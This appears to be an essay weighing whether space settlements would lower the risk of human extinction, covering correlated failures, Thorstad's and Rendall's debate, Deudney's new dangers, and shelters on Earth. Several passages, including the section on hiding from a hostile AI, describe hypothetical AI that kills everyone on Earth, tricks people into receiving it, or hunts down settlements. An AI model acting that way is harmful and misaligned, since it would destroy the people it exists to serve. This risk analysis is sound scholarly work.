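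Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit the story behind each future rather than taking them from observation. Their model always lets civilization restart, so it cannot show whether survivors would recover, but it can show how a poor recovery would affect a long project. In one future, a stock of 600 units lasts 240 years at 2.5 units a year. After a century of dormancy, people restart with 60 units, which last 24 years, too short to build a settlement that takes a century. In another, they regain 35% of a larger stock and use it more slowly, which gives them about 215 years before the next collapse.

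## How much would an independent settlement lower the risk?

A settlement that became independent in time would lower the risk of extinction only if it outlived whatever killed everyone on Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* puts readiness and survival into one formula. Over a period of T years,

reduction in risk = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt.

Here f(t) is the chance per year that Earth loses its whole population at time t, and q(t) is the chance that people elsewhere survive if that happens. q(t) is zero until the settlement is independent.

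Suppose the chance of losing Earth's population is 1% over a century, or about 0.01 percentage points a year. A settlement takes 30 years to build and then has a 90% chance of surviving Earth's loss. It doesn't reduce the risk during construction, but over the remaining 70 years it lowers the extinction risk by 70 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.63 percentage points, from 1% to 0.37%. Leaving out the construction time would overstate the reduction as 0.90 points.

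Turyshev chose these numbers to show how the method works, and 30 years is very optimistic given his own account of the biology. If the settlement took 70 years, the reduction would be 0.27 points. If it took more than a century, it would not reduce the risk within the century, though it could still protect people later. Finishing in 20 years instead of 30 would add 0.09 points to the reduction, slightly more than the 0.07 points from making the settlement perfectly reliable.

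### Two settlements, ten settlements and a shared cause

Extra settlements help only as far as they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that, after Earth is lost, there is a chance c that a single cause destroys every settlement at once. If it doesn't, each one fails for its own reasons with probability u. The chance of losing all n settlements is

c + (1 − c)uⁿ.

The table keeps each settlement's own chance of failure at 10% and changes only how much of that comes from the shared cause.

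| Chance of a shared cause | One settlement lost | Both of two lost | All ten lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

Even a 1% chance that a single cause destroys all ten settlements makes losing them all 100 million times as likely as it would be if their risks were independent. If that chance is 5%, the last eight settlements barely reduce the risk.

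Turyshev lists pathogens, software, command systems, conflict and astronomical events as possible shared causes of failure. Settlements that all ran their air supply on the same software, for example, could all fail from the same fault. In his smaller-scale example with repair robots, making repairs eight times faster cut the frequency of losses by a factor of only 1.36, because some breakdowns disabled a service that all the robots depended on.

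Trade could link settlements in the same way. In his 2022 essay *Security Among The Stars*, Christopher Lankhof warns that a local catastrophe could set off failures in other settlements it never touched. Preventing this costs money, so he sees a trade-off between settlements that pay their way and settlements that make humanity safer. A town on Mars that bought all its medicines from a town on the Moon might be richer for it, but it would lose its supply if the Moon town failed, so the two would protect humanity little better than one.

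Toby Ord accepts in *The Precipice* that humanity could have a good chance of lasting indefinitely if it lived in a growing number of places with independent risks. But he points out that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are correlated across planets. He considers two dangers almost completely correlated: AI that does not share human aims, and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Ord therefore thinks settling space would help but would come nowhere near making humanity safe.

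### Which disasters would a settlement survive?

An asteroid that hit Earth would not harm a settlement on Mars. If each planet had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a natural disaster that killed everyone on it, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 in 100 million. A settlement helps most against this kind of risk, but even perfect protection would lower the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points per century. The benefit would become large only over hundreds of thousands of years.

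**Supervolcanoes.** An eruption is also confined to one planet, and Lankhof lists it among the hazards that settlement would reduce immediately. Even a limited refuge might be enough if its people could return to Earth once the sky cleared. A commenter on his essay thinks a colony could start to provide a meaningful backup of this kind by 2050 to 2060. The colony would need enough people to start again and ships that could return without help from Earth, so 2050 looks early.

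**Nuclear war.** Soot and fallout would stay on Earth, and today's missiles cannot reach Mars. But q is the settlement's chance of surviving a war that kills everyone on Earth, and such a war would be far from typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of nuclear wars have a one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth. In the other 1%, somebody hunts down the survivors, and the chance is one in a thousand. About 91% of the wars that killed everyone on Earth would then involve hunting. If the settlement survived 95% of ordinary wars but only 30% of those with hunting, q would be 36%, even though the settlement would survive 94% of all nuclear wars.

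The same reasoning applies to any danger that people direct. The less likely a disaster is to reach every remote island and Antarctic station by chance, the more likely it is that, if one did, people spread it there deliberately, and they might also target Mars.

**Pandemics.** Distance would protect a settlement on Mars from a pandemic much better than one on the Moon. Ships would leave for Mars only once every 26 months, so if a disease spread unnoticed for six months, there would be roughly a one in four chance of a departure in that time. Infected passengers would often fall ill during the long voyage, and the settlers could refuse to let them land. If ships left for the Moon every ten days, about 18 could arrive before anyone knew there was a disease.

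Mirror bacteria would be harder to wait out. Sealed habitats on Mars might stay free of them, but if the bacteria had spread through Earth's soil and water, the settlers could not safely return to Earth. A colony that depended on going back would then die when its supplies ran out.

**Hostile AI.** A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes, so software could spread there far faster than any disease. Lankhof classes rogue AI as a hazard that settlement would leave unaffected. That is probably too strong, because some of the ways AI could kill people would not extend to Mars. For example, if factories run by an indifferent AI ruined Earth's air and farmland, people on Mars would be safe until the AI started building there too.

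**Tyranny.** If a lasting tyranny took hold on Earth, a free settlement might keep it from covering all of humanity. The settlement would be harder to coerce if it could survive without supplies, because a government couldn't starve it. But orders from Earth would arrive within half an hour, and soldiers within a year or so of a suitable launch date. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* notes that European powers could hold some distant colonies only through expensive military force. Distance made control more expensive, but the powers often paid for it anyway.

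### Thorstad's objection

These differences matter because a settlement protects best against the dangers that worry pessimists least. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), replying to people who think that spreading to other planets would end the time of perils. He agrees that settlements could greatly reduce natural risk. But Ord puts natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks.

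Thorstad allows that a settlement might also help with climate change, a risk Ord puts at 1 in 1,000. But most of Ord's total risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and Thorstad finds it hard to see how a settlement would help much with those. He asks whether "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would really defeat a machine that controlled all life on Earth, and why people who had designed a disease to kill everyone on Earth could not get it to another planet.

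By Ord's estimates, a settlement that removed all the risk from natural disasters, climate change and nuclear war would lower the total risk of 16.7% by about 0.2 percentage points. If it also halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the reduction would be almost 1.9 points. Ord attributes 10 points to AI, so a settlement that didn't reduce the risk from AI would leave most of the total risk in place.

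The superforecasters' estimates are much lower, but AI again accounts for most of the risk, at about four-fifths of the sum of their median estimates for separate causes of extinction. If AI makes up the same share of the risk in Turyshev's example, and a settlement gives no protection against AI but 90% protection against everything else, the benefit falls from 0.63 percentage points to 0.13.

Thorstad's point about pandemics is less convincing than his point about AI. He imagines attackers who want to reach every planet, but if a virus escaped from a laboratory by accident, nobody would be trying to take it to Mars. Spreading out might also protect people against some of the dangers that nobody has foreseen, to which Ord gives odds of 1 in 30, although he expects that some of these would be correlated across planets too.

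Thorstad argues only that settlement would not reduce risk manyfold, as ending a time of perils would require. A settlement could fall far short of that and still remove a tenth of the total risk, which many people would consider a great deal.

### Could some settlements hide from a hostile AI?

Matthew Rendall replies to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). He concedes that most settlements might remain vulnerable, but doubts that all of them would. An AI that spread as information would need a receiver as well as a sender. Some people would go into space to get away from Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to preserve humanity. Rendall expects many such groups to cut themselves off and work hard to stay isolated.

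He admits that their controls would not work perfectly. Twentieth-century totalitarian governments could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tricking people into tuning in. But a few settlements might manage to enforce the controls, perhaps with the help of a superintelligence of their own. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Stone Age conditions. Humanity would have a long future even if only a minority of the settlements lasted.

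Within the solar system, people could give up technology only on Earth. People on Mars would need machines to breathe, and a commenter on the essay points out that living on another planet would almost certainly take technology at least as good as today's. Using a friendly superintelligence to keep out a hostile one also assumes that the settlers have solved the problem that people on Earth failed to solve.

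Another commenter objects that an AI that wanted to kill people would not need anyone to receive it, since sending an automated probe is much easier than sending a colony. Rendall answers with the example of ten settlements around the solar system, some of which break off contact. He argues that an attacker would need strange motives to go after those isolated settlements, and would have to fight across a huge distance while the defenders watched the probe approach.

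The commenter replies that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do the same on every planet in the solar system. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and people on other planets would be easier to kill because their surroundings are much more dangerous. This seems right, because an AI with Earth's industry would be attacking towns where one hole in a wall can empty a room of air in minutes. The settlers might see an attacking spacecraft months ahead and still be unable to stop it.

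Rendall's stronger argument is about motive, but it applies on Earth as well. The commenter asks why an AI would bother to kill the isolated Sentinelese islanders in the Indian Ocean. If it would kill them because it wants all available resources for computing, it has the same reason to destroy a colony on Pluto. If it has no reason to kill them, some people survive on Earth and the settlement is not needed to prevent extinction. A settlement therefore prevents extinction only if an AI kills everyone on Earth but does not reach, or does not care about, people elsewhere. The indifferent factories are an example, and the settlement might then survive for decades or only until the AI expanded into space.

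Having more settlements would not help much if the same AI threatened them all. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of hiding successfully, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But if there were also a 50% chance that the AI could and would find and destroy every settlement, the figure would fall to about 33%.

Elon Musk still counts AI among the reasons for a backup. According to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026), he told the American magazine *Tablet* that natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI are risks to humanity.

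His other plans would also put AI in space. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) describes his idea for Starmind, a network of satellites for running AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports his October 2026 remark that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about its safety. A Mars town would also need a great deal of automation. By the time one was independent, there might be advanced AI everywhere people lived in the solar system.

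In the *Tablet* interview Musk also proposed storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, in case a new dark age made people forget how to maintain their technology. Such an archive would need no air or food, so it could survive disasters that killed a settlement. But it would help only survivors who could reach it, and people who had lost modern technology could not fly to the Moon. InternetUA notes that Musk has not explained how future generations would get access to it.

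### Protection between the stars

Distance protects people much better once they live around other stars. Wright and colleagues argue that fewer dangers can end a species with each stage of its expansion. Settlements around a nearby star would protect the species against a war between planets or a catastrophe involving its own star. Once it had spread across much of the galaxy, even exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation that can harm life over great distances) could not reach everyone.

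| Danger | Settlements in the solar system | Settlements around other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Impact or supervolcano on Earth | Almost complete protection | Almost complete protection |
| War across the solar system | Little | Good, unless someone sends weapons between stars |
| Catastrophe involving the Sun | Little | Good |
| Nearby exploding star or gamma-ray burst | Little | Good only if settlements are very far apart |
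| Pandemic | Good if no infected ship arrives | Very good |
| AI that seeks people out | Little | Uncertain, but often with years of warning |
| Tyranny | Some, because control is expensive | Good, because control is very slow |
| Vacuum collapse | None | None, if it spreads to them |

The risk of tyranny shows most clearly how settling Mars differs from settling other stars. Wright and colleagues argue that one ruler cannot govern places so far apart that a message takes a large part of a lifetime to arrive, so "an interstellar Napoleon" could never hold colonies more than about one lifetime away at the speed of light. A message takes at most 22 minutes to reach Mars, so distance would not protect a settlement there in this way.

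Distance also gives warning of anything that travels more slowly than light. If a threat sets out from d light years away at a fraction v of the speed of light, and someone sends a radio message as it leaves, the message arrives first by

d(1/v − 1) years.

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away. If a warning were sent when a probe launched, settlers there would have 38 years to prepare for a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, but only about two weeks for one travelling at 99% of it. They would have no warning of a harmful signal, because it would travel as fast as the warning. Their best protection against such a signal would be Rendall's approach of refusing to listen.

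Wright and colleagues argue that expansion can also continue despite a steady rate of failure, as long as colonies usually launch successful ships more often than they die out. In the standard mathematics of population growth, if each settlement founds new ones at rate b and dies at a lower rate d, the chance that a line starting from n settlements eventually dies out is (d/b)ⁿ. With twice as many foundings as deaths, that chance is 1 in 2 for a single settlement and 1 in 1,024 for ten. If settlements die faster than they found others, the line is certain to end.

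This calculation again assumes that the settlements die out for unrelated reasons. If a shared danger had even a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of killing everyone everywhere, humanity would have about a 63% chance of dying out within 100,000 years, no matter how many settlements it had.

Wright and colleagues consider one such danger, a fleet of self-copying machines sent to destroy all life. They expect the fleet to fail eventually, because colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years to improve their technology before it arrived. If the machines could adapt and won anyway, they would themselves be a galaxy-spanning civilization. That is a fair argument about whether an observer would find the galaxy inhabited, which is the paper's subject, but it doesn't reassure people who want humans to survive.

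Any protection from the distance between stars would also come very late. The probes now leaving the solar system would take on the order of 100,000 years to travel as far as the nearest stars. Faster ships are physically possible, but settlers would still have to build an independent society when they arrived. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who defends settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), notes that a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for an approaching catastrophe. Thorstad accepts this but replies that it will not be true for many millennia. If the greatest danger comes within the next few centuries, only settlements in the solar system could help, and AI, war and tyranny could still reach everyone there.

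## Could spreading out create new dangers?

Settling space could also make some disasters more likely. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that this added risk would outweigh the benefit of settlement. He thinks people should put off ambitious expansion for at least several centuries. *Not so dark skies*, an article in The Space Review by settlement advocate Al Globus, lists Deudney's six threats and their ratings. The last two columns of the table below are not Deudney's.

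| Threat | Deudney's rating | When it could begin | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between worlds | Catastrophic | Once settlements are independent | A long history of wars over territory and independence |
| Asteroids as weapons | Catastrophic | Once people can steer asteroids accurately | A history of turning new technology into weapons, but no case involving asteroids |
| Weaker limits on nuclear arms and other dangerous technology | Serious | During construction | Past arms races, plus a guess about how settlements would affect them |
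| Totalitarian government on Earth | Serious | Once settlements could threaten Earth | Mixed historical evidence |
| New human species with little concern for ours | Existential | Probably much later | Speculation |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | Existential | At any time | Past surprises from technology, with no guide to their size |

### While settlements are being built

Deudney starts with nuclear missiles, which he counts as space technology because they cross space on the way to their targets. He concludes that the use of space has made a catastrophic nuclear war more likely. He is right about the history, since the first satellites went up on rockets designed to carry warheads. But the missiles already exist, and Globus replies that civilian spaceflight has contributed little to missile programmes since those early rockets and that giving up on settlement would hardly reduce the threat.

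The Moon could be a newer source of conflict. Deudney (2023) notes in *The Dawn of the Age of DART* that analysts are already working through scenarios for clashes with China over the few dark craters that contain ice. The worry has precedent, since states have often fought over scarce resources and good positions. A fight over a crater would kill few people on the Moon, but it could spread to Earth, where the same governments have nuclear weapons.

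Deudney also expects rivalry in space to weaken limits on technologies such as AI. Gottlieb (2023) doubts this in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, because settlers would know that distance would not protect them from a hostile AI. Gottlieb adds that very advanced AI will probably arrive before large settlements or alongside them, which fits the forecasts of AI within years and settlements within generations.

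### Asteroids as weapons

In 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across to change its orbit. The same technology could one day push an asteroid towards Earth. According to Open Forum's *Planet wars*, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed such a "planetoid bomb" as a deterrent in 1964. The asteroid would be 2 to 8 kilometres wide and leave a crater 30 to 80 kilometres across. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro later argued that people would be more likely to misuse the technology than to need it against a natural impact.

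A deliberate attack could be a greater danger than a natural impact even if it is very unlikely. Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* gives the traditional estimate for an impact that would cause human extinction as about 1 in 100 million per year, so an attack would need to be only slightly more likely than that.

Deudney concedes that asteroids have little military appeal for countries on Earth, since a large impact would ruin the attacker's climate too. Settlers on Mars would not have that problem, so he thinks the danger would come mainly after settlement, when "egg-smashing with large rocks will be widely available".

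Asteroids would still make poor weapons because they are much harder to hide and aim than nuclear warheads. Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an attacker would have to time an asteroid's arrival to within a few minutes after months or years of travel. Defenders could see it coming and push it off course, since delaying it by a few minutes could make it miss. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* calculates that even an asteroid moving at 240,000 miles per hour would take 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth.

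This advantage depends on Earth having its own deflection equipment. Mars is closer to the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity, so a Martian mining industry might become better at moving asteroids than anyone on Earth. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, suggests that the danger might be temporary, because the technology that allows an attack also allows a response. Deudney wants a consortium of leading states to control asteroid deflection, with no government or company allowed to move asteroids alone. That seems sensible whether or not anyone settles space, because Earth needs a defence against natural impacts.

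### Would Earth fight its settlements?

Colonies have fought their founders even when both sides belonged to the same species and spoke the same language. The American colonies declared independence 169 years after the first lasting English settlement there. But Canada and Australia became independent without a war, so history shows only that such a conflict is possible.

Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler of how far a government can reach, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler suggests limits of about three months for a message to arrive and six months for an army. Mars is well within the limit for messages, but troops might have to wait up to 26 months for a launch opportunity. A government on Earth could therefore negotiate with rebels on Mars at once, yet be unable to coerce them for more than two years. (Four empires are a small sample, and all of them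 did most of their expanding before radio existed.)

Deudney also fears that a world government facing attack from space would become totalitarian. Globus answers that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany faced no greater outside threat than some countries that stayed democratic, and that North and South Korea developed different political systems in similar circumstances. These cases show that an outside threat does not always lead to totalitarianism, but it could still make it more likely.

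A war between Earth and Mars would cause extinction only if it killed everyone on both planets, or if the survivors later died out. If Martians destroyed Earth with an asteroid, billions of people would die but humanity would survive on Mars. In Slava Turyshev's example, a settlement lowers the chance of extinction over a century by 0.63 percentage points. The settlement would cancel that benefit if it added a 0.63% chance of a war that caused extinction. Someone who also cares about deaths short of extinction should tolerate much less risk, because even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 8 million expected deaths.

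Globus complains that Deudney never compares settling space with staying on Earth. On the superforecasters' estimates, waiting 300 years would mean about a 4% chance of extinction, roughly four-fifths of it from AI. If a settlement gave no protection against AI, having one for the whole period would reduce the 4% by less than one percentage point. Waiting is therefore less dangerous than Globus suggests, and a fairly small added risk of total war could outweigh that reduction. Milligan raises the more practical objection that nobody has the political means to make every government and company give up as many plans for space as Deudney wants.

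### Torres's argument about distant civilizations

The philosopher Émile Torres is more concerned about a time when humanity's descendants live around many stars. Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a government would be trapped in a war of all against all. The argument, published in Nautilus under the name Phil Torres as *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), runs roughly as follows.

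1. Scattered populations would diverge through natural selection, and much faster by altering their own bodies and minds, until they became separate species with different values.
2. They would struggle to understand or trust one another, so each might mistake its neighbours' defences for preparations to attack.
3. No common government could keep the peace across such distances. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a star 20 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back.
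4. Threats of retaliation would fail if victims could not tell which of perhaps billions of species had attacked them, or if the first attack destroyed them.
5. Even a peaceful species might therefore strike first, in case a neighbour did so later.

Torres concludes that spreading out could make annihilation more likely. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), John Danaher reads the argument as showing only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. This is a much weaker claim than saying war is likely, and nobody could rule out such a war if people stayed on Earth either.

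Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a neighbour will destroy you someday. A successful first strike would remove the threat, but after a failed one the neighbour would destroy you. If you cared only about survival, an attack would make sense only if you were more than 95% sure it would succeed. If the neighbour had ten settlements and you had a 99% chance of destroying each, your chance of destroying all ten would be about 90%, too low to justify an attack.

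Spreading out can therefore discourage a first strike. But that deterrent is weaker if the survivors could not tell who had attacked them, because a failed strike would then be much less dangerous to the attacker. So Torres's argument is weakest for Earth and Mars, where there would be only one suspect, and strongest for a galaxy with many societies that don't know one another.

### Ćirković's reply

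Ćirković's first objection is that Torres assumes beings of the far future will have the instincts of today's humans. Aggression and territoriality came from natural selection, and he expects minds that can copy and redesign themselves to lose both. He admits that they could still fight over goals or ideology, but thinks Torres has to show that such motives would be strong enough to make them fight.

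This is the least convincing part of his reply. Elsewhere he argues that a species bent on building spaceships would outcompete one bent on making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. That competition is a kind of natural selection, and it might also favour aggression. The objection also doesn't apply to the first few centuries, when settlers would still be ordinary humans.

Ćirković makes a stronger point when he says that Torres treats very different kinds of expansion as the same. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach nearby stars, and millennia to cross the galaxy. The worst problems Torres describes arise only at the largest distances, so they hardly apply to a town on Mars. But Ćirković goes too far when he compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires. If Kohler is right, no empire could have held together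 with delays that long.

Ćirković also considers some of Torres's weapons fantastic. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way, for example, would take at least tens of millions of years and more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. But an attacker would only need to destroy the places where people lived.

He also argues that humanity will diversify anyway. People can alter their genes, merge with machines and invent new ideologies without leaving Earth, where hostile groups would be much closer together than in space. If diversity inevitably led to war, someone would have to suppress it on Earth too. He finds that conclusion repugnant and points out that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. The historical point is fair, but a government could limit weapons without limiting how people live.

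Finally, he argues that staying home would not keep humanity safe if there were other intelligent species. They could take the resources humans left unused, and if expansion does make a species more aggressive, Earth would be an easy target. Torres assumes that no such species exist. Humanity may well be alone in the galaxy, so this part of the reply is persuasive only to people who think aliens are reasonably likely.

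### Does distance help the attacker or the defender?

Ćirković makes a good argument against interstellar wars of conquest. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, because an invading fleet would arrive after decades without new supplies, and the defenders could concentrate their forces and destroy anything worth capturing.

It works less well against attackers who only want to destroy. A one-kilogram object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as eight Hiroshima bombs, and it needs no supply line. Planets follow predictable orbits, so an attacker could aim at one years in advance. Defenders might have decades of warning if someone saw the launch, and they could move small habitats out of the way. Nobody has fought a war like this, so claims about who would win are speculation.

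Within the solar system, settlements would be fragile and much easier to reach. Globus thinks their fragility would make settlers avoid pointless provocation. It might, but fragility would also make a surprise attack more effective.

### Would they have anything to fight over, and how soon?

People spread among the stars would have little reason to fight over resources. Ćirković notes that even if people had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would be left undefended, though with 100 billion stars the figure would be one billion. Danaher adds that isolated groups with no shared resources and little contact would have less reason to fight than people crowded together on Earth. But Hobbes thought people also fought out of fear and for reputation, and having empty star systems nearby would not reduce fear. The argument from abundance is also weaker near Earth, where good sites for water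 and transport are limited.

Natural selection would take a very long time to split humans into separate species. Modern humans and Neanderthals could still have children together after several hundred thousand years of mostly separate evolution. Genetic engineering could be far quicker, though people could also use it on Earth. Political differences can lead to war within a few generations, as they did in America. The early danger is therefore an ordinary war between humans. The war between species that Torres describes would come much later or require technology that does not yet exist.

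### Is one civilization safer than many?

In July 2026, Harry argued in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* that splitting up would put a civilization at greater risk than staying together and facing astronomical dangers. The paper is mostly about vast engineering projects to keep Earth habitable after the Sun changes. Harry warns that settlers around another star would diverge from the home civilization in ideology and technology, and that their descendants might return after a few million years and wipe it out. Harry reasons that, unlike astronomical disasters, the development of civilizations can't be predicted, so a civilization that had to leave should move all together.

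But an unpredictable danger is not necessarily a larger one, and Harry gives no probability for either kind of danger. The comparison also leaves out the chance that a civilization destroys itself while everyone lives in one place, although Harry acknowledges elsewhere that long survival would require a near-zero yearly chance of self-destruction. The warning is about settling other stars. Within the solar system, Harry counts separation between habitats as an advantage, because losing one would not mean losing them all.

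Harry is right that the risk of some war grows with the number of civilizations. Ten civilizations form 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance per century of a war that destroyed both sides, the chance of at least one such war would be about 4.4%. But it would take at least five of these wars to kill everyone, whereas with two civilizations, one war could kill everyone. More civilizations can therefore mean more wars but a lower chance of extinction, unless one aggressor destroys the rest in turn.

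Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that distance makes it hard for a central authority to punish aggressors. It proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe. That might prevent attacks, but if every settlement relied on the same system, a single flaw in it could endanger them all.

### Suffering on a very large scale

Some critics fear that humanity will survive and spread suffering more than they fear its extinction. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. Settlers might make other planets habitable and fill them with wild animals, many of which would starve or be eaten. Torres adds that someone might run computer simulations containing billions of minds in agony. Althaus (2019) recommends improving the quality of the future rather than focusing only on preventing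 extinction.

Human history gives this worry some support. Tomasik points out that many intelligent people eat meat although they know how farm animals suffer, so advanced civilizations might also be indifferent to suffering. The idea that a computer simulation could suffer at all is much more speculative.

Ćirković replies that Torres counts the suffering in such simulations but not the happiness, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth whether or not people leave. Gottlieb adds that a larger population will almost always contain more suffering, even if nearly everyone is glad to be alive, so he would count expansion as a catastrophe of this kind only if it made lives much worse on the whole.

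In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) calls settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival but warns that its harms could outweigh the benefits. Gottlieb describes one of Kovic's examples, in which 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do today, 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to change its atmosphere, and 500,000 on Mars are even worse off. Gottlieb says that if the settlers' lives are still worth living, this future is better than one without them under most moral theories. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness could disagree, and might even see preventing extinction as a reason against settlement. Even so, Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards.

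## Would shelters and prevention on Earth protect us for less?

Preparing for disasters on Earth would almost certainly cost less than settling Mars, and it would not create a rival power on another planet. But it could replace a settlement only if it prevented the disasters that might kill everyone, or kept some people alive through them.

The main argument for Earth is that even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on than Mars. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that protected farms here would still have the planet's air pressure, gravity and accessible water. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs left the air breathable, and some small mammals, birds and crocodiles survived without any shelter. A crack in a bunker wall would let in cold or dusty air, while a crack in a Martian habitat could kill people within minutes. Nobody knows, either, whether children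 could grow up healthy in Martian gravity.

This argument is weaker for dangers that persist outside the shelter. If mirror bacteria spread through the soil, people in a shelter would have to filter their air for generations and might never be able to farm outside. An AI hunting survivors could reach a bunker in Arizona sooner than a town on Mars, though the town might not last much longer.

### What people could do on Earth

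| Measure | Dangers it would cover | How long it would work | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed shelters | Fallout, nuclear winter, pandemics and distant impacts | Years on stored food, longer if residents grew their own | Many fallout shelters, but only small experiments in sealed living |
| Remote islands | Pandemics and much of a nuclear winter | Indefinitely, if islanders could feed themselves | Inhabited now, mostly without plans for losing imports |
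| Submarines | Pandemics and fallout that begin while they are at sea | About three months | In service as warships, not as refuges |
| Food made without sunlight | Darkness after a war, eruption or impact | As long as power and factories lasted | Small-scale production |
| Stored knowledge | Collapse, but not extinction | Centuries or longer | Archives on Earth, and a few small ones sent to the Moon |
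| Asteroid deflection | Asteroids found years ahead | Decades or more for each asteroid | One successful test |
| Disease surveillance | Natural and engineered pandemics | As long as governments paid for it | Working for known diseases, patchy for new ones |

Islands are the cheapest refuges because people already live on them. Several Pacific countries kept Covid-19 out for about two years, although cargo ships kept supplying them. In a worse disaster the ships would stop, so islanders would need seeds, hand tools and a way to fish without imported diesel. Storing these would cost far less than building anything in space.

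A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, so its food supply usually limits a patrol to about three months. Sailors who were underwater when a plague began might be among the last healthy people alive. But a crew of 150, most of them men, could do little on its own to rebuild the population, and in a nuclear war the enemy would hunt missile submarines. Submarines might be most useful for carrying healthy people to an island with its own food.

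Making food without sunlight matters more for saving billions of people than for preventing extinction. Lamps could not feed everyone. Crops in Slava Turyshev's Mars settlement would need 6.7 kilowatts per person. At that rate, feeding 8.2 billion people would take about 55 terawatts, roughly 16 times the electricity the world now generates. Turning wood into sugar or growing bacteria on natural gas would take far less power, but companies make such foods only in small amounts. Growing food under lamps for five thousand people would take 34 megawatts, which one small power station could supply.

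Asteroid deflection has had the clearest test of any way to prevent a disaster. NASA's DART mission cost about $325 million and changed its target's orbital period around a larger asteroid by 33 minutes. Turyshev cautions that deflection depends on how early astronomers find an object and on the object's properties. An asteroid 10 kilometres across would have about 240,000 times the volume of DART's target, so the same method would need decades of warning or far more spacecraft. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of those is on course to hit Earth this century. A large comet from the outer solar system could still arrive with only a year or two of warning.

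Disease surveillance would make the other refuges more useful, because an island can close its harbour in time only if someone notices the disease. If infections doubled every ten days, an outbreak found 60 days sooner would have infected 1/64 as many people. Health agencies already test sewage and some travellers for known viruses. To find a new one, they would have to read all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and is much less common.

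### A bunker or a Mars colony?

Nick D and Rob S (2019) wrote *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* for a contest on the blog Slate Star Codex, in which people who disagreed wrote essays together. They agreed that sealed communities were the best protection against disasters that nobody could prevent, but one wanted to build them on Earth and the other in space.

They based the cost of a shelter on the world's largest office building, which cost $1 billion in today's money and has room for 4,000 two-bedroom homes, or $250,000 per family. For Mars, they used Elon Musk's estimate that transport alone would cost $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining city of a million people. For the shelter's 16,000 residents, that would be $1.6 billion to $160 billion.

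Both figures are probably too low. An office building has no farm, sealed air supply or power station, and lighting crops for 16,000 people would take about 107 megawatts. Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona, cost about $150 million for eight people, though it included a rainforest that a shelter wouldn't need. Stored food would be much cheaper than growing it. Ten years' worth of wheat for 16,000 people weighs about 36,000 tonnes and would cost about $11 million at $300 a tonne. A shelter could therefore be fairly cheap if it only had to outlast a nuclear winter, but not if it had to run forever. The Mars estimate probably leaves out even more, because a chip factory can't be shrunk to 1.6% of its size to suit a town with 1.6% of a city's people.

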